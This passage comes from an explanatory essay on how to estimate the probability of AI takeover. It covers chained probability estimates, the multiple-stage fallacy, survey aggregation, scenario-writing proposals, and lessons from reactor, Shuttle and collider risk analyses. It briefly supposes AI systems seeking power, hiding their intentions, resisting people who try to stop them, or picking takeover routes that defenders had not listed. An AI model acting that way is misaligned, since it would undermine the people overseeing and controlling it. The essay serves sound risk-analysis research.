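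Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the remaining problems, some of which are specific to loss of control. There are no historical cases for checking whether a list of scenarios is close to complete, and there is no agreed way to break a scenario into steps. Cybersecurity analysts share a catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK, so two teams can describe the same attack in the same terms. Two teams modeling loss of control might choose entirely different steps, which would make it hard to tell why their answers differed.

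Analysts also cannot check any model of catastrophic AI risk against past events, as they can check a flood model against flood records, because the catastrophes have not happened and people build the models to prevent them. Most models assume without good reason that their steps are independent, and they usually describe one fixed situation, although defenders and AI systems both adapt. Because a model includes only the scenarios that somebody thought of, Jackson and colleagues suspect that many current models give a lower bound on the risk, while a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound.

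Few experts understand both AI and a particular danger, so some researchers have used language models in their place. This is awkward for estimating the risk of loss of control, because the models producing the estimates are the same kind of system that might cause it. As models become more capable, their estimates could be biased in ways that are hard to detect.

The workshop's most practical suggestion was to build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models might give estimates of the total risk that differ by a factor of ten, yet both predict that one safety measure would reduce it more than another. That ranking could be enough for someone deciding which measure to fund, but a government could not use it to judge whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

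In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, examined whether AI could feasibly cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, but didn't estimate how likely this was. They concluded that it would be immensely difficult, but that they could not rule it out. This finding can't be used to estimate any of Carlsmith's six probabilities, because a feasible scenario may have a one in three or a one in a billion chance of happening. The study also concerns extinction, which would be harder to bring about than takeover.

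## Where do step-by-step estimates go wrong?

The chain rule is a theorem, so it gives the right answer if the numbers put into it are right. Forecasters of a takeover have to guess those numbers, and a few common mistakes can each change the result by a factor of five or more, some raising the estimated risk and others lowering it.

### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 50%. If the steps are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose the first step still has a probability of 50%, but each later step has a probability of 80% once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16%, about ten times as high.

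The steps towards a takeover could easily be related in this way. A company careless enough to release a flawed AI system may also be slow to notice that the system is seeking power, and a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage is probably good at resisting people who try to stop it. But if early damage frightens governments into acting, the later steps become less likely. If each later step had a 30% chance, the total would be only 0.12%.

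The best-known real case is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver thought Trump would have to survive six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Trump won the nomination, though Silver's estimate was still only 12–13% in early January, according to Morris (2016).

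One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The odds midway through the race are better evidence. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, so Silver's method gave him a 50% × 50%, or 25%, chance of passing the remaining two. Prediction markets gave him about 74%. A candidate who has won early primaries and outlasted most rivals has usually done so because many voters like him, which also helps him collect delegates. Silver probably estimated the last stages by picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, before he had won any primaries.

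Replacing the last two stages with the market's 74% raises the original estimate only to 4.6%, so the probabilities for the earlier stages must also have been too low. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six stages at about 70% each give 12%, so setting each stage 20 percentage points too low had made the total nearly eight times too low. Multiplication may not explain the whole error, however. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) argued that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them without a real statistical model.

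### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treats Silver's forecast as an example of a general mistake, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. He says the number is too small partly because people don't take the earlier stages into account when estimating later ones. Even those who try usually don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than living through one. People also overlook other ways of reaching a stage.

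His remaining explanation is that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. The market's 74% for Trump's last two stages implies something like 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. A pundit who gave those figures would have sounded overconfident. But a forecaster who never goes above 60% for any stage can't give more than 4.7% to an event with six stages or 0.6% to one with ten, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

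Long chains of events really are less likely, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that he never estimates step by step and advises others not to. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal accepts that Silver probably ignored the links between stages, but points out that a long, hard presidential campaign does reduce an outsider's chances. Anyone who ignored the stages would have overestimated the chances of earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, whose popularity soon faded.

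A step should lower the estimate only if it is a real obstacle. Dividing a campaign into twelve steps instead of six makes it no harder to win, so a careful forecaster's overall estimate should stay the same. Forecasters can test themselves by merging some steps and estimating again. Carlsmith's three-step version of his argument gave nearly the same overall estimate as his six-step version. This mildly suggests that the number of steps didn't make his estimate low, although he may have had the six-step answer in mind.

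In Yudkowsky's other example, the programmer Jeff Kaufman multiplied a long series of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Kaufman replied that each probability did assume success at the earlier steps, that he knew of no other route to success that was nearly as likely, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He still defends the approach in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, because people asked about a large and uncertain event have little to go on, and a model makes them think through what has to happen.

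A reader of the exchange found a weakness in this defence. Kaufman had given only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that reason would make most of the later steps more likely too. Kaufman would have had to revise roughly thirty probabilities to account for such explanations. Takeover forecasters have the same difficulty, because to estimate whether people would lose power for good after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, they have to imagine why nobody had prevented the damage.

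Kaufman also reasonably asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives systematically low estimates, and uses AI takeover as an example. But two forecasts chosen because they look bad can't establish how often the method fails.

Estimating an event's probability without breaking it into steps can also go wrong. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes the estimate from a long chain of steps too low and a direct guess about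 a rare event too high.

### Routes missing from the list

If a catastrophe could happen in five independent ways, each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. An analyst who thought of only one of them would report 2%. If all five routes would succeed in exactly the same circumstances, the total is still 2%. A shared cause therefore lowers the probability that at least one of several routes succeeds, although it raises the probability that every step in a chain happens.

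Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks estimates like Carlsmith's should start from what has to go right to prevent a catastrophe, rather than what has to go wrong to cause one. He lists these requirements in his 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. There must be some way to use early advanced AI to make the world safer, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the leading organisation must be run well enough to use the solution. In his view, catastrophe is the default because failing to meet any one of these requirements is enough to cause it.

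Suppose survival needs six such things and each has a 70% chance. The chance that all six go right is 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of catastrophe. This calculation multiplies the requirements for survival instead of the steps to catastrophe, but it can go wrong in the same ways as Silver's. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 70% will now overestimate the chance of catastrophe. If competent developers would also be better at alignment, the requirements share a cause, and survival is more likely than 12%.

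Step-by-step estimates can overstate safety if they treat the routes to it as independent. Alignment might turn out to be easy, testing might reveal flawed systems before release, or governments might stop the most dangerous projects. If any one of these would be enough, and each independently has a 50% chance, people stay safe 87.5% of the time. The chance is lower if the routes tend to fail together, as they may in a secretive race between companies or countries. Developers would have less time for alignment and testing, and governments would be less willing to intervene.

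Neither list establishes what happens by default. A realistic model probably needs both, because a single takeover attempt is a chain of steps, but there may be many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of fifty succeeds. Soares's picture fits better if the first serious failure would be irreversible, because people then have to succeed every time. Carlsmith's fits better if weak systems fail visibly first and people learn from those failures. Their dispute is therefore largely about how much warning people will get and how well they will use it.

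### Uncertain inputs

Forecasters are often unsure of the probabilities they put into a chain. In a three-step chain, for example, a forecaster might think each step has a probability of either 10% or 90% and consider the two equally likely. The average for each step is 50%. If the three uncertainties are unrelated, the chance of all three steps happening is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Suppose that one unknown fact, such as whether advanced AI systems tend to hide their intentions, determines the probabilities of all three steps. Either every step has a probability of 10%, which gives 0.1% for the chain, or every step has a probability of 90%, which gives 72.9%. The average is 36.5%. The forecaster is as unsure about each step as before, but the estimate for the chain has nearly tripled because the uncertainties share a cause.

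A geometric mean gives a much lower answer. The geometric mean of 10% and 90% is 30% (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9), and three steps at 30% give 2.7%. This result is the same whether or not the uncertainties share a cause, so it doesn't reflect the difference between 12.5% and 36.5%.

In the first case, where the uncertainties are unrelated, the true risk could be 0.1%, 0.9%, 8.1% or 72.9%, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 respectively. The average is 12.5%, but half the time the risk is below 1%. One low step is enough to make the product small, and high steps can't make up for it because multiplying by 90%, or even 100%, never increases a probability.

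### “Dissolving” AI risk

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses this feature to argue that the danger is much lower than most people who worry about AI believe. Its author, a health economist, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at about 15% and said an estimate as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. The essay estimates the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI at 1.6%.

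In one survey, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step in an adapted version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that somebody builds AGI. The average estimates ranged from 57%, for whether power-seeking AI would grow strong enough to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for whether there would be strong incentives to build and use AGI. The six averages multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%, which is higher, as Yudkowsky would expect, but not by much.

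The author then simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, the computer picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. About half of the simulated estimates were below 3%, and the author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

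The 1.6% and the 18.7% both come from the same answers and use the geometric mean of odds. The 18.7% comes from averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying those averages, while the 1.6% comes from multiplying answers to produce simulated estimates and then averaging the estimates. The ordinary average of the simulated estimates is 9.6%.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
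|---|---|---|
| Three-step example, unrelated uncertainties | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| Three-step example, shared cause | 36.5% | 4.9% |
| Survey, answers from different people mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Survey, each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The simulated estimates are meant to represent different worlds we might be living in, which makes them rival hypotheses, like Freitas-Groff's reference classes, so they should be combined with an ordinary average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10%, which can't be right, because the same calculation also gives 10% for tails. The essay uses the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 50% here, but only because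 the example is symmetrical. According to the essay, about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

The 1.6% is a poor summary of people's opinions, even though the geometric mean is better suited to several noisy estimates of the same quantity. The opinions it summarizes belong to imaginary people, and almost all the real respondents thought the risk was higher. The figure is also sensitive to a few very low answers, and when the author removed the most extreme ones, it rose to about 7%.

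The comparison with alien life does not justify the essay's choice of average either. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is an even chance that there are none, so seeing none should not be surprising. The average is misleading here because the question is whether any civilisations exist, not how many. For AI, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of the event, so the ordinary average of 0% and 100% gives the correct answer, 50%.

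Mixing different people's answers is a separate problem because it treats their views on the six steps as unrelated. The essay itself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If AGI came from copying a human brain, for example, it might arrive at a different time and be easier to align, so an answer about one step should affect the answers about others. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raises the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%. Some of that difference may come from missing answers, and some of the correlation between a person's answers may reflect general optimism or gloom rather than real links between the steps. In the table, the choice of average still appears to affect the result more than the mixing does.

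The essay puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread of possible risks, and this part of the argument is stronger. Suppose you are told that your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but the figure is an average of houses wired by a bad electrician, which have a 50% risk, and ordinary houses, which have a 1% risk. You would want to find out who wired yours before deciding what to do. Similarly, the essay recommends finding out which steps towards a takeover separate dangerous worlds from safe ones. The most promising step was whether an AI that began to seek power could be contained. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave an average of 76% for containment failing, compared with 57% for all respondents, and this one step explains most of the difference between the two groups' totals.

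However, the spread of survey answers measures how much respondents disagree, not how much the risk varies across possible worlds. If everybody answered 50% because they had no idea, the simulation would find no uncertainty at all. The author says the weakest part of the argument is using a survey to represent the real range of risks. The essay also assumes that only the most dangerous AGI matters, but people who contain one system may still fail to contain the next. If ten systems each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

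### Scenario writers and underwriters

Step-by-step estimates leave out any route to catastrophe that nobody has listed, and better averages can't fix that. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to find more of these routes. One team would write detailed stories about AI catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how often each kind of event might occur and how much damage it would do. An agency would add up the results, publish them and commission the next story.

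Carpenter and colleagues took the idea from the American government's terrorism insurance programme, which already asks insurers to imagine unprecedented attacks. One of its scenarios is a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and a radioactive metal that the wind carries about 10 kilometres. In their AI version, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent from cheap ingredients and spreads it through the New York subway. A story this detailed can also show where somebody could have intervened, such as when the terrorist asked the AI for help or bought the chemicals.

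One model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of writing scenarios moves some from the third group to the second. For example, an imagined event that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss. Without the writing exercise, an analyst who accounts for only a quarter of that risk underestimates the yearly loss by $150 million.

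The best part of the proposal is that it separates writers from underwriters. A vivid story tends to seem likely, and people who have spent weeks writing one are badly placed to judge its probability. Independent underwriters can read a scenario about the end of the world and decide that it has almost no chance of happening. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, though they acknowledge that anxious underwriters could push an estimate high enough to trigger an unnecessary ban.

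But the terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it looks, because insurers mainly use it to estimate how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. They know far more about the price of buildings and medical care in Atlanta than about how often AI systems might escape human control or what a permanent loss of control would cost. The detail of the stories is also a problem, because a bombing at one exact street corner has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of similar attacks without counting any attack twice.

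The mathematical case for the proposal also makes the generous assumption that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Nothing guarantees this for AI takeover, since no real event would show the underwriters that their estimates were consistently too high or too low. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that imagined catastrophes can't provide this check. They also warn that writers may favour dramatic or familiar dangers, and that one disaster can set off others, which their basic model does not include.

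No matter how many scenarios the writers produce, nobody will know how much of the danger lies in the ones they haven't thought of. An AI system trying to take control might choose a route because it was missing from the published list. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but that would make it harder for outsiders to notice what the writers had missed.

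## How well did such estimates work for reactors, spacecraft and physics experiments?

Reactor designers, rocket engineers and physicists have had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. Such disasters later happened in reactors and spacecraft, so we can compare those estimates with the actual record. Most of the step-by-step calculations were too low by a factor of ten or less. The worst errors came from people who ignored the available data.

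### Melting reactors

In 1957 American researchers calculated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people if the cooling and the containment both failed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

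By the 1970s the commission wanted a calculation instead of a poll. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff, led about 60 people through three years of work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the regulation of reactors, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. American reactors of the types studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core. By the rule of three, this record ruled out only risks above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the risk of a melted core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, about 300 times lower, so nearly all the evidence for that lower figure came from the calculation.

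Analysts could estimate how often a reactor core would melt because pumps, pipes and valves fail, and operators and maintenance crews make mistakes, often enough to leave records. They used event trees to follow faults through thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. This path would melt the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Analysts added up the frequencies of all the paths to get the total.

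With 100 reactors running, a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor implied an average of one core melt every 200 years. The team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre. They allowed that such probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would change the overall risk much.

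Critics disagreed, and the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Some of the data were inadequate, some of the statistics were wrong, and outsiders could hardly follow the calculations well enough to check them. No one could prove that the trees included every route to an accident.

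The reviewers also criticised the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. In March 1975 a worker's candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire knocked out several cooling systems. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would have made this seem almost impossible, so underrating common causes could make the estimate too low. But the operators improvised another way to cool the core, and Rasmussen's team had given no credit for such improvisation, which could make the estimate too high.

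Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare dangers. The method had already revealed a valve problem that was the largest contributor to the risk in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

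Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), agency historian Tom Wellock writes that the accident rescued the discredited method, and that regulators could then use it to make reactors safer rather than to prove they were safe.

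The team had foreseen the kind of accident but not the details. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the calculation left out the control room's inadequate instruments, which they consider the main reason the leak led to a melted core.

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents that melted reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1975 estimate. If the estimate had been exactly right, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. But three accidents are too few to determine the rate precisely, and they are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year.

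The comparison also depends on which accidents are counted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events, depending on whether the three Fukushima meltdowns, which followed the same tsunami, are treated as one event or three. Five events would make the rate 1 in 3,000 reactor-years. However, Chernobyl was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never studied, so it is a poor test of their figure. Operators also learn from accidents, as *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes, so an average over fifty years may overstate today's risk and understate the risk in 1975. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000. Benjamin and colleagues therefore conclude that the risk in 1975 was four to ten times the estimate.

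The reviewers were right that the estimate's error bounds were too narrow, and right to refuse to say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The electricity industry's research institute replied more confidently, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four. Experience has since shown that they were too optimistic by a factor of about four.

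Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the calculation. In their view, only Fukushima resulted from a danger that the analysts had properly included, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted rate. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a single accident that they classified afterwards. But it fits the reviewers' suspicion that much of the problem was what the trees left out.

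### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers had a useful record of past failures but refused to use it. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the inquiry. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

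A safety officer had found 121 failures among nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 4%. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and that great care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, so the risk per flight was double. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

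Officials also took successful flights as evidence of safety, even when those flights had shown signs of trouble. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion found after one earlier flight, so officials claimed a safety factor of three, even though the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all.

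| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, a consulting firm's engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983, R. K. Weatherwax, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA managers, reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| 1995, NASA's first step-by-step analysis, covering some systems | 1 in 131 |
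| 1998, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, full analyses after the second accident | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |
| What happened, 1981–2011 | 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. If the engineers had been right, it would have been 39%. The engineers' figure also matched the later flights well, although NASA had redesigned the rocket joints by then. After Feynman reported the figure, NASA flew the Shuttle 110 more times and lost one, *Columbia*, in 2003.

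NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied a detailed model, built with knowledge from thirty years of flying, to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. The estimated risk was about 1 in 12 on the first flight and hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not dealt with its main causes. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, there was only about a one in eight chance that the 24 flights before it would all be safe. Those flights were also weaker evidence of safety than the managers believed, since by the rule of three they were still consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 8 per flight.

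John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", according to a press report reposted by collectSPACE. That is fair if he meant that nobody could have calculated 1 in 12 before the first flight. But it doesn't excuse the managers' estimate, because Weatherwax had reached an estimate of 1 in 35 by 1983 and anyone could have counted failed rockets.

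Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed study just before *Challenger* would have found only about a fifth of the actual risk. Both accidents came from dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated. The rings could fail in the cold, and foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. The risk could also rise without anyone noticing. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive, more debris hit the orbiter and the recalculated risk went up by about 80%. The change first affected a flight in December 1998, the same year that NASA's analysts produced their most optimistic estimate.

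New rockets generally fail more often in their first few launches than in later ones. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems from around the world and found that 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Engineers reduced the failure rate by finding and fixing what had gone wrong, which was possible because they could try again after a failed launch.

### Burning air and collapsing planets

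Physicists have sometimes had to rule out disasters that would have allowed no second attempt. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen, and the project continued. In 1946, a year after the first test explosion, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed a fuller analysis at the Los Alamos laboratory. They calculated that at every temperature the hot air would lose more energy as radiation than the fusing nitrogen would release, so the reaction would die out. They gave no numerical probability and recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

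Konopinski and colleagues were right about the atmosphere, but eight years later designers from the same laboratory badly underestimated a hydrogen bomb. They expected the test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers had a sound theory but too narrow a model. They had left out the reactions of lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel, which supplied most of the energy. In their 1946 analysis, Konopinski and colleagues had guarded against error by choosing assumptions that favoured ignition, whereas the bomb designers wanted a best guess. Even so, Castle Bravo shows that expert physicists can overlook the most important reaction in an experiment they know to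 be dangerous.

Particle colliders later raised similar fears. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. They also allowed for the possibility that strangelets made in a collider would move more slowly and so be more dangerous. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

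Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the analysis ignored what others later called the anthropic shadow. They used their argument from the dates of planets to put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues present the omission as a flaw that the experts had missed. If Thomas is right that survival does count as evidence, the mistake was in Tegmark and Bostrom's objection instead. Either way, careful researchers made a mistake in an argument about the planet's safety.

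Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several reasons not to fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole. They argued that a black hole made there would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped. If it did neither, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or be a kind that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Their paper gave no probability, but Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

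### When the argument may be wrong

A probability as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ cannot be anyone's overall estimate of the risk, because the chance that the physicists have made a mistake is far larger. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

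0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the calculation more precise would therefore hardly reduce the risk, but having independent experts check it might.

The one in a thousand chance of a flaw is reasonable, and perhaps too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The underlying theory can also be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

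The other one in a thousand, for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, has much less support. A misprint makes a safety argument unsound without making the disaster any more likely. If we put this chance at one in a million instead, the total falls to about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. The right figure is our prior, meaning the probability we would give to the catastrophe without the argument. The formula shows that a tiny calculated risk is not enough to establish safety, but it doesn't give the size of the real risk.

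Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong is more useful when there is evidence about what happens if it fails. Suppose somebody in 1985 was 90% sure that NASA's managers had good reasons for putting the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and thought that otherwise it would fail as often as a mature rocket, about 1 time in 50. Their estimate should have been 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500. A 10% doubt about the managers' reasons would have raised the estimated risk about 200-fold, and the rocket record would have justified the increase.

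Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, which means the two risks cancel out. Another objection is that some doubt will always remain, but independent arguments can make it much smaller. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The separate arguments for the Large Hadron Collider's safety help reduce doubt in this way, although the same two physicists wrote them all and may have overlooked the same problem in each. The collider has caused no disaster since it began colliding particles in 2009, but we can't tell from this whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

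These cases are a biased sample of risk estimates. People remember *Challenger* and Castle Bravo because something went wrong, and pay less attention to calculations that turned out well. The physics cases have the opposite bias, because if a calculation about the atmosphere had been wrong, nobody would have survived to write about it. All three fields also had advantages that many others lack. Reactor engineers had records of thousands of parts, rocket engineers could watch their designs fail, and physicists had theories tested by decades of experiments.

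*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also uses *Challenger* as a precedent for warnings about AI, arguing that the evidence differs only in degree because NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either. But the engineers had damaged O-rings from earlier flights and the record of nearly 2,900 rockets, and nobody has a comparable record of capable AI systems permanently escaping control. When an estimate is not tiny, doubt about the argument behind it can lower the estimate as well as raise it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI takeover at 10% but admits a 30% chance that the reasoning is unsound. The estimate falls to about 7% if the forecaster would otherwise have said 1%, and rises to 16% if the forecaster would otherwise have said 30%.

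## What do panels of experts and forecasters say?

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about a risk that nobody could yet calculate, and forecasters of AI takeover still have to do much the same. *Elicitation* means collecting such judgements by a set procedure, so that everyone answers the same question, gives reasons and can reconsider. The largest elicitations about AI produced estimates from well below 1% to more than 20%, but the panels were mostly answering different questions, so this range doesn't show how much they disagree.

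### How a panel arrives at a number

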